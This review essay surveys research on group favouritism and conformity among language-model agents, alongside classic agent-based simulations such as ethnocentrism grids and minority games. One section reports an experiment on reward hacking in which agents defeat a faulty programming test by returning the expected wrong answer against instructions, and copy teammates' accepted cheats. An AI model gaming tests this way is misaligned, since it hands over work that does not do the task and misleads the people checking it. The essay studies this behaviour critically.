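Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, ran a close copy of the experiment with 64 agents on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, each playing a student at the same school. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, which set the points for two other students. In one version, column 7, the middle one, gave both students 12 points, and column 1 gave one student 18 and the other 6. When both students belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was column 6.8 or 6.9. When one student came from the agent's own group and one from the other, the average was 4.2, close to column 4, which gives the insider 15 points and the outsider 9.

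The agents favoured their own group more when doing so hurt the other group less. When each extra point for the insider meant about two fewer for the outsider, the average column they chose was 4.7. When it meant about half a point fewer, the average was 2.8. Their choices also drifted further towards their own group over repeated trials, as they wrote reflections on earlier trials into memory.

The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human. The averages were then all between 6.70 and 7.05, whoever the two students were.

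Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to patterns the model absorbed from human social data, and its disappearance to a learned norm about humans. Their experiment can't confirm either explanation, because they tested only one model and didn't vary its training. The set-up is also so close to Tajfel's that the model could have reproduced his result from textbook accounts. In addition, the researchers told the agents in the prompt that their own outcome depended on how others allocated points, which gave them some reason to expect group members to favour one another.

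### When giving costs something

The agents in that experiment gave away points they could not have kept. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found no published minimal-group experiment on language models in which agents could keep points for themselves, and so built one in which giving points away left an agent with fewer of its own.

Eight agents, called A1 to A8, formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log of what it gave, what it received and which group everyone belonged to. By the end, the log held about thirty entries. Chen then gave each agent a series of single decisions, each in a separate call with no memory of the previous ones. The decisions were in matched pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent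 could see its log. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, using about 4,400 small societies and 3.3 million calls in total.

The task had two versions. In the costless version, the agent had to give all ten points to the two candidates. In the stake version, it could also keep points for itself.

Chen measures favouritism, F, as the points that go to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the points that go to the other candidate. Two differences then separate the label from the history:

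cue effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label and history) − F(label, no history)

In the costless task, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra had a cue effect of 9.57. An agent with neither a label nor a history has no way to tell the candidates apart, so its favouritism should be about zero. With the label alone, the agent therefore gave its own group about 9.8 points and the other about 0.2. The history effect was only 0.43, but the two effects add up to 10, the most that the scale allows, so history could not have added more.

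In the stake task, the same model's cue effect was 2.25 and its history effect was 7.75, which again add up to 10. An agent with a label and a history gave everything to its own side and kept nothing, as in the costless task, but most of this favouritism now depended on the history.

| Model | Cue effect, costless | History effect, costless | Cue effect, stake | History effect, stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
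| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When the agent could not keep points, the cue effect was above 3 points in twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models. When the agent could keep points, the effect shrank in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. The history effect in the stake task was between about 3.5 and 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models, and it grew with the length of the history. It was near its maximum after two rounds in gpt-5.6-terra but still growing after ten in gpt-4.1 and o3.

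Chen concludes that a bare label does little once a decision has a cost. But part of the drop in favouritism is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps six of its ten points can give its own group at most four more than the other. When Chen reworded the costless prompt step by step, adding the option to keep points led the agent to keep about four, and the cue effect fell to about 2.6. The label loses much less of its influence when measured by the own group's share of the points given away. The agent gave away about six points, roughly 4.3 to its own group and 1.7 to the other, which is a share of 72%. A costless cue effect of 6.23, like that of gpt-4.1-mini, corresponds to a share of 81%.

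The same arithmetic inflates the history effect. Agents on most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points without a history and at most 2.8 with a history. Watching others give for ten rounds made them more generous, and if an agent already leans towards one candidate, this alone widens the gap between what the candidates receive.

The wording of the prompt matters too, especially for smaller models. When Chen rewrote the stake task in plain prose, gpt-4.1-mini's history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. In the nine strongest group-sensitive models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for those nine.

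### Familiar names and labelled strangers

Favouritism often persisted when Chen hid the group labels but left the names and the log in place. Earlier researchers had taken such results as a sign of lasting group bias. *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) reported 500-turn simulations of six model families, in which agents trusted their own group more when labels were visible. According to Chen, Lee interpreted the favouritism that remained without labels as a bias that standard audits miss.

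But an agent whose log lists A3 as a fellow Blue can recognise A3 without seeing the label again. Chen therefore offered agents the same two candidates under new random names that did not appear in the log. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the agents could no longer match the candidates to individuals in their logs.

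When labels were visible, the new names made almost no difference on 11 of the 15 models, because agents could still use the label to connect a candidate to the history. Agents also applied their history to strangers. When Chen introduced two newcomers who had a group label but no record of dealing with anyone, gpt-4.1-mini showed a history effect of 3.49 points towards them, nearly as large as the 3.77 it showed towards agents it had played with.

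This is group favouritism in the strict sense, since the newcomers had done nothing to earn it. But the agents' attachment to their group is shallow. In a later experiment with unequal group wealth, on 14 of 15 models, agents that had moved to another group favoured strangers with the new label over strangers with the old one.

### Scripted histories

Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what agents learn from a history. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group again favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent and the candidate from the other group had always been generous to it. These tests used the stake task with labels hidden. Positive numbers mean that the agent favoured its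 own group.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
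| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism was at most 1.6 points on each of the eighteen models after an even history, and negative on all of them after a history in which the agent's own group favoured the other side. A model that was only reciting Tajfel's result would favour its own group whatever history it had seen, so recitation cannot explain the effect of history. It could still explain the large label effect in the costless task, where the agent sees no history.

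Chen calls the mechanism conformity, meaning that agents do what they have watched their group do. The scripts suggest that at least three habits contribute to it. In the first script, members of the agent's own group had also been generous to the agent, so favouring them could be repayment. Chen tested this by showing agents only half of the record. When gpt-5.6-terra saw only its own past allocations, it still favoured its group by 6.33 points, although it had no favours to return. When it saw only what others had done, it favoured its group by 8.43 points. Agents therefore repeat their own past behaviour as well as copying others.

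Reciprocity also matters, and in capable models it can outweigh group membership. Given a stingy insider and a generous outsider, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider. More capable models seem better able to keep track of who did what, while weaker ones fall back on group membership.

Two of the models that looked impartial, gpt-6-astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, copied what others did. When agents formed their own history, gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much the same. But both favoured their own group by more than 5 points after reading a history in which others had done so. gpt-6-astra's agents had kept splitting evenly because they opened with even splits and so saw only even splits. A town made up entirely of such agents would probably stay even, but the same agents could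 favour their own group in a town where others had already begun to.

Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity towards the other group (−3.23) but hardly copied favouritism towards its own (0.83). No OpenAI model showed this asymmetry. Chen ran only eight societies per condition on each Claude model, but gaps this large are unlikely to be noise.

Chen also tested whether conformity predicts how agents react to events not included in earlier tests. In one such event, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the others went along. On 12 of 15 models, the agent then gave much less even to group members who had taken no part, and on most models it kept 8 or 9 of its 10 points instead of giving them to the other group. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, gpt-5.6-terra favoured its group by 2.3 points if nobody had done anything about it, 6.1 if the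 culprits had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. Chen sees this as support for conformity, since a reprimand shows what the group as a whole accepts. But keeping one's points after mistreatment looks more like lost trust than imitation.

When a group member won a prize and shared it, agents on nearly every model changed only how they treated the winner. Chen had expected them to become more generous to the whole group. Establishing a norm apparently requires repeated behaviour.

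### Whose answers agents believe

Group labels also affect which claims agents accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. Soffer and colleagues then told each model it was in Group Blue. The rate rose to 16.4% when the other seven were also Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were Green.

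People respond in the same direction as the models, but much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, 32% conformed when there were no groups, 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. In the models, a majority from another group lowered conformity more than a majority from their own group raised it. The lower conformity helped here only because the majority was always wrong. The models discounted the majority's answer because of its source, without checking whether it was correct.

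The models differ from people when one participant gives the right answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a single such ally reduced human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the models' own group made no difference when the majority was also from that group. An ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4%, on average across three kinds of group label. If the models had simply copied human conformity from text, they should have copied this well-known effect of an ally too.

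Asking the models to reason before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the group effect. With the colour labels, the rates were 8.0% when the majority came from the model's own group and 4.8% when it came from the other group. This is encouraging for agents that reason at length, though Chen's strongest effects came from recent models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

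Groups in real life are rarely as arbitrary as Blue and Green. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defined groups by personality and background. The researchers gave an agent a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and showed it answers from one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. In the main test, the two peers gave different wrong answers. The researchers compared how often the agent switched to each peer's answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly on its own.

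For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the similar peer was ahead by 4.3 percentage points when the two peers' personas were almost equally similar to the agent's, and by 20.8 points when the gap in similarity was largest. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the lead grew from 0 to 35.5 points. A correct answer also helped more when it came from the similar peer. At the largest gap, GPT-4o's accuracy was 87.0% when the similar peer was right, 58.0% when the dissimilar peer was right, and 52.8% when both were wrong.

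Hiding the personas removed most of the bias, which shows that the descriptions caused it, though perhaps not through group loyalty. In one example from Lei and colleagues, the similar peer is a data scientist known for analytical thinking, and the dissimilar one is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. An agent could trust the data scientist more on an exam question without any group loyalty. The bias was also larger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, which fits a model that relies more on peers who seem reliable when it is less certain of the answer.

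In cases where GPT-4o was wrong to trust the similar peer, simply telling it to judge answers without regard to who gave them reduced the bias more than two elaborate reasoning procedures did. The preference is evidently easy to override, at least on questions with a correct answer.

### Labels that divide a team

In the experiments so far, researchers told agents about groups and then watched whom the agents favoured or believed. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) studied a label that a developer might reveal by accident, the name of the model behind each agent. They built teams of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models. In one game the team had to agree on a leader, and in another it had to agree repeatedly on a member to remove. The team succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained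 anything by supporting its own family.

In each round, an agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. Del Giudice and colleagues drew a network of which agents later adopted each other's votes, and used a standard algorithm to find clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, on a scale where about 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Without labels, the score was never above 0.08. With the true family names, it was between 0.24 and 0.53 in the leadership game and between 0.55 and 0.76 in the removal game.

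When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the agents' model names, so that an agent running on a Qwen model might be called Gemma, the clusters mostly matched the false names rather than the real models. Colour names such as teal and coral also produced clusters. Agents were therefore not drawn to a familiar writing style or a brand's reputation.

The division made the teams worse at their task. On average, labelled teams needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. In a version with difficult science questions, labelled teams answered correctly about a tenth less often.

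This result fits Chen's finding that a bare label had its largest effect when favouring one's own group carried no penalty, since an individual agent lost nothing by voting with its own label. The voting pattern could also arise without favouritism. A team that must agree on someone to remove needs a way to narrow the choice, and a visible label provides one, because an agent can propose removing a teal member and expect others to think of the same thing. The pattern would then be an effect of the interaction rules. This could explain why the clusters were tighter in the removal game, but it is less convincing for the leadership game, where following the labels split the vote and delayed agreement.

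### Copying a cheat

If agents conform in general, they should also copy behaviour unrelated to groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with cheating on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass it, such as returning the expected wrong answer, and to report any task they could not complete.

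When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, one of the models that Chen found responded most strongly to history.

Agents copied cheating more often when it had been approved. In one experiment, 96% copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record included an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

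Cheating also spread without any marks of approval. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one programming problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so exposure to cheating does not always make it spread.

The influence weakened once the agent could no longer see its source. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This matches Chen's finding that favouritism disappears when agents can no longer connect the candidates to the log. In both cases, the model's parameters stay the same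 and the behaviour depends on the text in its context.

The parallel with Chen's stake task is imperfect, because copying a cheat was useful. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, and a teammate's cheat showed the agent how to pass it. An agent that copied a lopsided split in Chen's task gained nothing and gave up points it could have kept. In addition, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. The rules produced this initial cheating, and conformity then multiplied it.

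Claude Opus 5.5 again stood apart. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of copying.

### Where the conformity comes from

These experiments show when favouritism appears, but not why models conform. People in the training text go along with their groups, so models could have learned to conform from what the text describes. Pretraining also rewards models for continuing any pattern, including ten rounds of lopsided splits, whether or not people produced them. gpt-5.6-terra's tendency to repeat its own invented record fits this explanation well. Post-training is another possible cause, because it rewards answers that people approve of and may teach models to look for signs of approval. Vaid mentions both human text and training on human preferences as possible causes, and the cheating experiments do not separate their effects.

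Chen's comparison of eighteen models can show that conformity varies, but not which stage of training is responsible. All eighteen are finished commercial products. None is a base model, and no two differ only in their training text.

Post-training may affect whether agents favour their own group. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents stopped doing so when the outsiders were human, and Soffer and colleagues found that models did not significantly discount a human majority. Soffer and colleagues suggest that post-training, which rewards deference to people, may override the usual bias against outsiders. A simpler explanation they offer is that the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human all along, so adding the label changed little.

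Claude Opus 5.5 copied favouritism towards its own side less readily than generosity towards the other. This is harder to explain by pattern-continuation alone, which would lead a model to copy both equally. Post-training is a plausible cause because it can change one side of a group bias and leave the other. In the models tested by Hu and colleagues, for example, instruction tuning reduced only the hostility. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, copied both kinds of history almost equally.

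## How groups and group bias form without human text

All language models are trained on text about people who side with their own group, so experiments on them cannot show whether such text is necessary for group bias to form. Simulations can show this by using much simpler agents that are not trained on any text. Some of these agents consist of a few inherited settings, others of a set of counters or a small neural network.

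### Helping only one's own colour

The best-known example is a simulation that the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published in 2006 as *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*. Each agent occupies one square of a grid and has one of four colours, which its neighbours can see. One fixed rule determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and another whether it helps neighbours of other colours, which makes four types of agent. Ethnocentric agents help only their own colour, altruists help everyone, egoists help nobody, and cosmopolitans help only other colours.

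Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009), in *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks*, reran the simulation on a grid of about a million squares. The grid starts empty, and each round has four steps:

1. A newcomer with a random colour and random rules appears on an empty square.
2. Every agent's chance of reproducing is set to 12%. Each pair of neighbours then meets once. An agent that helps lowers its own chance by 1 percentage point and raises its neighbour's by 3.
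3. Each agent reproduces with the resulting probability if there is an empty square next to it. The offspring takes that square and copies its parent's colour and rules, with a 0.5% chance of a change in each.
4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%.

If the rules made no difference, each type would make up about a quarter of the population, because newcomers' types are random. After three million rounds, 77.3% of the agents were ethnocentric, 9.3% were egoists, 8.2% were altruists and 5.2% were cosmopolitans.

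Patches of helpers outgrow patches of egoists. Each agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing. An ethnocentric agent with four neighbours of its own kind and colour loses 4 percentage points by helping them and gains 12 from their help, which brings its chance to 20%. An egoist in the same position loses nothing and reaches 24%, so it does better at first. But its offspring settle next to it and don't help either, and an egoist surrounded by egoists has only the original 12% chance.

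Altruists also reach 20% among themselves, but they lose to ethnocentric agents at the borders between colours. Suppose an altruist and an ethnocentric agent of different colours are neighbours, and each also has three helpful neighbours of its own colour. The altruist helps four agents and gets help from three, which leaves it at 17%. The ethnocentric agent helps three and gets help from four, which puts it at 21%. Its descendants gradually take over the altruist's territory.

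The agents in this simulation don't learn, and newcomers are as likely to favour other colours as their own. But Hammond and Axelrod gave the agents visible colours and rules that can depend on them. They also placed offspring beside their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour is probably a relative with the same rules. Colour therefore helps predict which neighbours will help in return.

According to De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, Hammond and Axelrod tried a wide range of settings, and ethnocentric agents came to predominate in all of them. Changing who meets whom matters more. In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) let agents move to random empty squares and gave them a memory. Some agents used it to judge a neighbour by its group, and others to judge it as an individual. When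 nobody moved, 75% of the agents judged by group, and most of these helped only their own group. When more than 2% of agents moved each round, about 80% judged neighbours as individuals, mostly by repeating whatever that neighbour had last done to them.

Lima and colleagues found a similar dependence when they replaced the grid with a network in which a few agents have very many links. When links were two-way, 70.5% of agents were ethnocentric, but when links were one-way, each type made up about 25%, the share that random newcomers alone would produce. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) also reports that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups, so cooperation does not require favouritism.

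Agents in a town run by language models do not have offspring, so they could develop favouritism this way only if developers copied the successful agents and kept the copies close together.

### Outsiders who all seem alike

Favouritism can also arise among agents that learn but don't reproduce. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, Montrey and Shultz (2019) randomly gave each of 1,000 agents one of two tags and linked each agent to ten others. Linked agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 3. An agent always scores more in a given round by not cooperating, but two agents that cooperate both do better than two that don't.

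For each partner, an agent estimates two probabilities from past rounds. One, p, is the probability that the partner cooperates when the agent cooperates. The other, q, is the probability that the partner cooperates when the agent defects. The agent cooperates if

3p − 1 > 3q

Both estimates start at ½, so every agent begins by defecting. After n rounds of mutual defection, q is 1/(n + 2). After five such rounds it is 1/7, and cooperating now looks better, because its expected payoff is 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, while that of defecting is 3 × 1/7 ≈ 0.43. Two partners have usually had the same experience with each other, so they tend to start cooperating at about the same time, and p then rises. Cooperation settled at about 84%, and tags made no difference.

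Montrey and Shultz then changed only how agents tracked outsiders. Agents still kept separate estimates for each member of their own group, but only a single pair of estimates for all outsiders, as if the other group were one individual. This imitates a known human bias, outgroup homogeneity, which makes it harder for people to tell members of another group apart. Cooperation with outsiders rose quickly and then collapsed, while cooperation within each group lasted.

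The collapse comes from misplaced blame. Agents do the opposite of what they intended 1% of the time, and each round 1% of them are replaced by newcomers who start out defecting. When a member of its own group defects, an agent stops cooperating with that member, and the two can later make up. When an outsider defects, the agent lowers its opinion of the outsider's whole group and defects against members who did nothing wrong. They then blame the agent's whole group, and the defections spread.

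Montrey and Shultz found less favouritism when cooperation was more beneficial and when there were more groups, since each breakdown in cooperation then involved fewer neighbours. With only two groups, cutting the number of neighbours to three did not reduce favouritism.

The agents in this simulation have no preference for their own group, but Montrey and Shultz programmed them to remember it better. The simulation shows that this difference in memory is enough to cause favouritism, but not how the difference would arise. The language-model agents in Chen's experiments also generalised from a group to its members when they applied their history to labelled newcomers, but they did this for both groups.

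### Choosing partners by colour

In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, studied agents that start with no group bias in their rules or memory. They trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In their game, six players pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples. A boat moves fast only if both rowers paddle. A player can also flail, which slows the boat and makes a paddling partner lose points, so it matters whom a player rows with. Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it throughout the game.

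Each learner trained with bots from a community of 20. Half of the bots were purple and half were teal, and half of them always cooperated by paddling. The researchers varied how closely colour matched behaviour, from no relation at all to communities in which every bot of one colour paddled and every bot of the other flailed. They then tested the learners with new bots whose colour revealed nothing, and counted whom they rowed with:

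D = |Pc − Tc| + |Pd − Td| − |Pc − Pd| − |Tc − Td|

P and T stand for purple and teal partners, and c and d for cooperators and defectors. A learner that rows 18 times with purple cooperators, 18 times with purple defectors and 7 times with each kind of teal bot scores 22. A learner that rows 18 times with cooperators of each colour and 7 times with defectors of each colour scores −22. A learner that chooses partners at random usually scores between −10 and 10.

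The score rose roughly in proportion to the correlation between colour and behaviour in training, and it was slightly negative for learners trained in a community without that correlation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected the score to jump as soon as colour was informative at all, because a learner that maximises reward should then rely fully on colour.

The learners relied on colour less when they had more opportunity to judge individuals. The table shows the average score by the number of races in a game.

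| Learner | First of 2 races | Last of 2 races | First of 8 races | Last of 8 races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 17.8 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 17.8 | 14.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners with memory became less biased during a game, but none reliably ignored colour, even though they could see the badges and the other boats' speeds.

In this experiment, the researchers supplied the correlation between colour and behaviour. The bias came from the training data, here the actions of bots, and changed when the data changed. The same happened when Hu and colleagues trained models on partisan tweets. The correlation did not depend on the learner's own colour, so a teal learner that trained with cooperative purple bots had as much reason to prefer purple partners as a purple learner did.

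### Opposed crowds without groups

In an older family of models, agents split into opposed crowds even though there are no groups for them to see. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't consult one another and know only past attendance. Any forecast they all share turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

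Arthur gave each simulated person several forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing.

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang (1997) reduced the problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the smaller side win. In *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues (1999) gave each player a single setting, p. All players can see which side won the last time the recent results followed the same pattern. A player chooses that side with probability p and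 the other side with probability 1 − p. It gains a point for winning and loses one for losing, and if its score falls below −4, its p changes by a small random amount.

In a population of 101 players, most ended up near 0 or 1, either nearly always going against the last result or nearly always following it, rather than spreading out evenly or settling around ½. A game with three players shows why. Suppose one always follows the last result, one always does the opposite, and one tosses a coin. The first two are always on different sides, so the coin-tosser puts whichever side it joins in the majority and loses every round. The other two each win half the time.

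Johnson and colleagues got essentially the same split when they filled the shared record with random entries, so what the players predict hardly matters as long as they all see the same prediction.

The split depends on the payoffs. Hod and Nakar (2002), in *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, made the penalty for losing larger than the prize for winning. Players then gathered around ½ and collectively did worse than if they had tossed coins. In a population of 10,001, a prize about 3% smaller than the penalty was enough to change the pattern. So a developer could create or remove opposed crowds by slightly changing a reward, without changing what the agents know.

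### Language models at the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had commercial language models play the El Farol game and reported that "controlling tribes emerge". In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit of a resource with one or two units available. If they requested more than was available, the system overloaded. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and the system did not overload, or if it made no request and the system did overload. Otherwise it scored −1.

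The agents saw recent attendance and their own results. They could not communicate and did not know who the other players were or that those players were language models. Five of the six prompts also gave the agent a personality, such as an optimist who expects that the bar will not be too crowded.

Mori and Johnson compared these agents with random ones that each go with probability C/N, where C is the number of places and N the number of agents, so that demand matches capacity on average. With three agents and one place, each goes with probability 1/3, and an overload requires at least two of them to go:

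P(overload) = 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 25.9%

The main results are overload rates of 53.8% for smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, and 72.5% for larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would be wrong to compare these figures with 25.9%, because they come from games with four agents and two places. In those games, a random agent goes with probability 1/2, and an overload requires three or four agents to go:

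P(overload) = 4 × (1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 31.3%

The smaller models thus overloaded the system 1.7 times as often as the random agents, and the larger ones 2.3 times as often.

This baseline reflects what an operator would want, but the agents were prompted to maximise their own scores, and the scoring rule encourages overloads. If the other three agents each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go, an agent that goes wins when at most one of them goes, which happens in 4 of 8 cases. An agent that stays away wins only when all three go, which happens in 1 of 8. If exactly two go, the agent loses either way. An agent should therefore go more than half the time. Going and staying away become equally good when every agent goes about 65% of the time, and the system then overloads in about 57% of rounds. Agents with no training on human text that went at random 65% of the time would therefore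 do slightly worse than the smaller language models did.

The larger models exceeded even that figure. But Mori and Johnson warn that model size may not be the cause, because their runs with large and small models may also have differed in the mix of personalities and in how they added randomness.

Personality clearly mattered. In games with three agents and one place, all using large models, the system overloaded in 25% of rounds when all three agents were cautious, 70% when they were contrarians, 81% when they followed trends and 89% when they were optimists. Fair coins would give 50%. Mori and Johnson attribute much of the overload to agents that reason alike and so act together. If the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

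Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where p is each agent's probability of going. A positive correlation therefore makes large surges more common. However, by Mori and Johnson's own measure, the agents' choices in these games were close to uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each go 80% of the time would overload the system in about 90% of rounds, so the optimists' result needs no coordination. They went often because their prompt led them to expect room.

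The "tribes" come from an analysis Mori and Johnson did after the games. They pooled 154 agents from 43 runs and described each by five statistics, such as how often it went and its longest wait for a unit. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the agents into three clusters, a number they chose themselves.

| Cluster | Share of agents | How often its members went | Prompts linked to it |
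|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% of rounds | 73% of optimists and 74% of trend-followers |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 43% of agents with no personality |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 58% of cautious agents |

No game had more than four players, so most members of a cluster never met, and no agent could have known that its cluster existed. The clusters mostly reflect how often agents went, which the prompts influenced. Mori and Johnson accept that the wording of the prompts may partly explain the clusters.

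### A grouping rule from outside

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that do belong to groups during the game. His seven agents ran on six small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one GPT-2 model used twice. The models do less than the word "agent" suggests. Each model receives the latest demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. Separate code, which knows the capacity, adds up the probabilities of all digits that would leave no overload. Call the result f. The code then makes the decision by tossing a coin that comes up "go" with probability

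p · f + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Here p is a setting much like the one in the 1999 minority game. If f is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 goes 80% of the time and one with p = 0 goes 20%. The code also adjusts p during the game.

In the most elaborate version, another rule assigns agents to tribes. An agent gains or loses loyalty to its tribe depending on how they perform, and when its loyalty falls too low, the code moves it to the tribe whose p values best match its own. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents typically formed two opposed tribes of three, with one agent left over.

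In the run that Johnson presents in detail, the three GPT-2 agents formed one tribe, two Pythia agents and one OPT agent formed another, and the second OPT agent joined neither. Johnson points out that the two OPT agents did not group together, so the agents sorted by disposition and not by model family. But he had set the dispositions himself, and the tribes match their order exactly: the GPT-2 agents started with p at 1, 0.83 and 0.67, the lone OPT agent at 0.5, and the other three at 0.33, 0.17 and 0.

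Adding the grouping rule, which divided the agents into tribes, reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were two places for seven agents, but increased them when places were plentiful. Johnson attributes this to the size of the blocs, because a bloc of n agents that always act together adds to the swings in demand in proportion to n². Two blocs of three and a single agent give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for one bloc of seven. The effect of scarcity held up when Johnson randomised the starting values of p.

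Johnson also reports that some agents do very well while the system fails. With one place, followers in the tribal version won 84.2% of rounds while the system overloaded in 91.5%. An agent that goes can win only when there is no overload, which happened in 8.5% of rounds, so the followers must have won mostly by staying away. They were therefore not a dominant tribe that took the resource for itself.

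GPT-2 and the other models learned from human text, but in this experiment they only continue a list of numbers. Johnson and colleagues found in 1999 that agents split into followers and contrarians even when the shared prediction was random, so the language models may not be needed for the split. Johnson leaves open whether such agents would form groups without the added rule.

### Favouritism or sorting

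To show group favouritism, an agent must be able to tell who belongs to its group and to treat some agents differently from others. In the bar games, a request uses up capacity that everyone shares, so an agent cannot direct a benefit or a loss at a particular agent.

| Simulation | Can an agent tell who is in its group? | Can it treat one agent better than another? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Axelrod | Yes, by colour | Yes, by helping | Group favouritism |
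| Montrey and Shultz | Yes, by tag | Yes, by cooperating | Group favouritism |
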